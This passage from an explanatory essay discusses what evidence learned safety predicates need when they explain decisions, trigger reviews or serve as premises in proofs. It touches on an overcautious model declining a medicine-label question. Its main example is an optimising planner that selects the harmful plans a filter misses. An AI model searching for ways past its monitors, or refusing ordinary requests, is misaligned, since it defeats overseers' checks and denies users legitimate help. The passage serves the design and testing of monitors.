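| Question about a medicine label that an overcautious model declines | no | no | yes |
| Ordinary painkiller advice to someone with an allergy | yes | no | no |

Three yes-or-no properties have 8 combinations, so 256 predicates can be built from them. The two kinds of training text rule out all but 64. These 64 all fit the training labels perfectly, and they include harm, alarming wording and refusal themselves. Labels for the three other kinds of text would leave 8. More examples of the first two kinds would still leave 64, so a large test set that resembles the training set gives little evidence of which predicate the probe has learned.

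A developer who wants people to review the model's harmful answers cares about the cases where the model did not refuse. A probe that tracks refusal would be close to useless there, even if it had scored well on a test that mixed threats the model refused with recipe requests it answered.

Language models with concept bottlenecks still have this problem. In a language model built around named concepts, such as Steerling-8B, a developer could read a value named "harmful" directly instead of fitting a probe. But harmful content could reach the output through the unnamed channel while that value stays low. The company's figures are not enough to show whether a single named value represents only what its name describes. To find out, a tester would need human labels of harm for texts like those in the last three rows, and a measure such as CTL for the value itself. Machine labels would be unsuitable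 because the labelling model may also respond to alarming words.

Optimisation can also make such a predicate less reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm may track people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises against the proxy, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a planning system considers 10,000 harmful plans, and a learned filter misses each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, independently. On average, ten plans will pass, and the chance that at least one does is above 99.99 per cent. If harmful plans serve the system's goal best, it will choose one of the plans that pass. A low miss rate on random plans therefore gives little protection when the system searches for plans the filter misses.

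### What each use of a concept requires

The evidence that a learned predicate needs depends on its job.

| Use | Most damaging fault | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a decision | The value carries other information, or the answer doesn't depend on it | Leakage scores for that concept; accuracy with unnamed channels off; tests that alter the concept's region in the input |
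| Triggering a review | Misses among the cases that need review | Miss and false-alarm rates on cases like those in use, labelled by people |
| Premise in a proof | Any miss under the stated conditions | A contract with measured conformance in each condition; evidence on how errors cluster; a proof about the same value that the controller reads |

Leakage is a serious fault when a predicate is used to explain a decision, but it may be harmless when the predicate only triggers an action. If a "bone spur" score also tracks the severity of the disease, a clinic that refers patients with high scores to a specialist may even benefit from the leakage, as long as it doesn't tell them that the score means they have a spur.

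For triggers, whether a predicate's error rates are acceptable depends on how rare the harmful cases are. Suppose 100 of a service's 100,000 daily conversations are harmful. A predicate that catches 95 per cent of these, with false alarms on 2 per cent of the rest, flags 95 harmful conversations and 1,998 harmless ones. That may be acceptable for triggering a review, but it clearly isn't for automatic punishment. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of monitors that check learned perception while a system runs, starts from the view that nobody should blindly trust such outputs in safety-critical decisions. Such a monitor can be useful even if its predicate is imperfect, because a miss leaves the system no worse off than it would be without the monitor, provided that operators don't relax their other precautions.

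A premise in a proof allows much less error. Average error rates are not enough, even under the right conditions, if someone may try to cause an error. Sinha and Zhang describe experiments in which small deliberate changes to an input removed a concept from a model's output, or introduced one, while the final answer stayed the same. Neither accuracy on ordinary images nor a check of the final answers would reveal this.

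The conditions also have to hold while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup when they appear, since the controller of a moving car can't simply be turned off. For the landing system, the monitor would check the light level and the angle of the sun, which are easier to measure reliably than "runway visible". If the monitor were itself a network trained to recognise "conditions under which the detector works", the proof would depend on another learned predicate, which would need its own contract.
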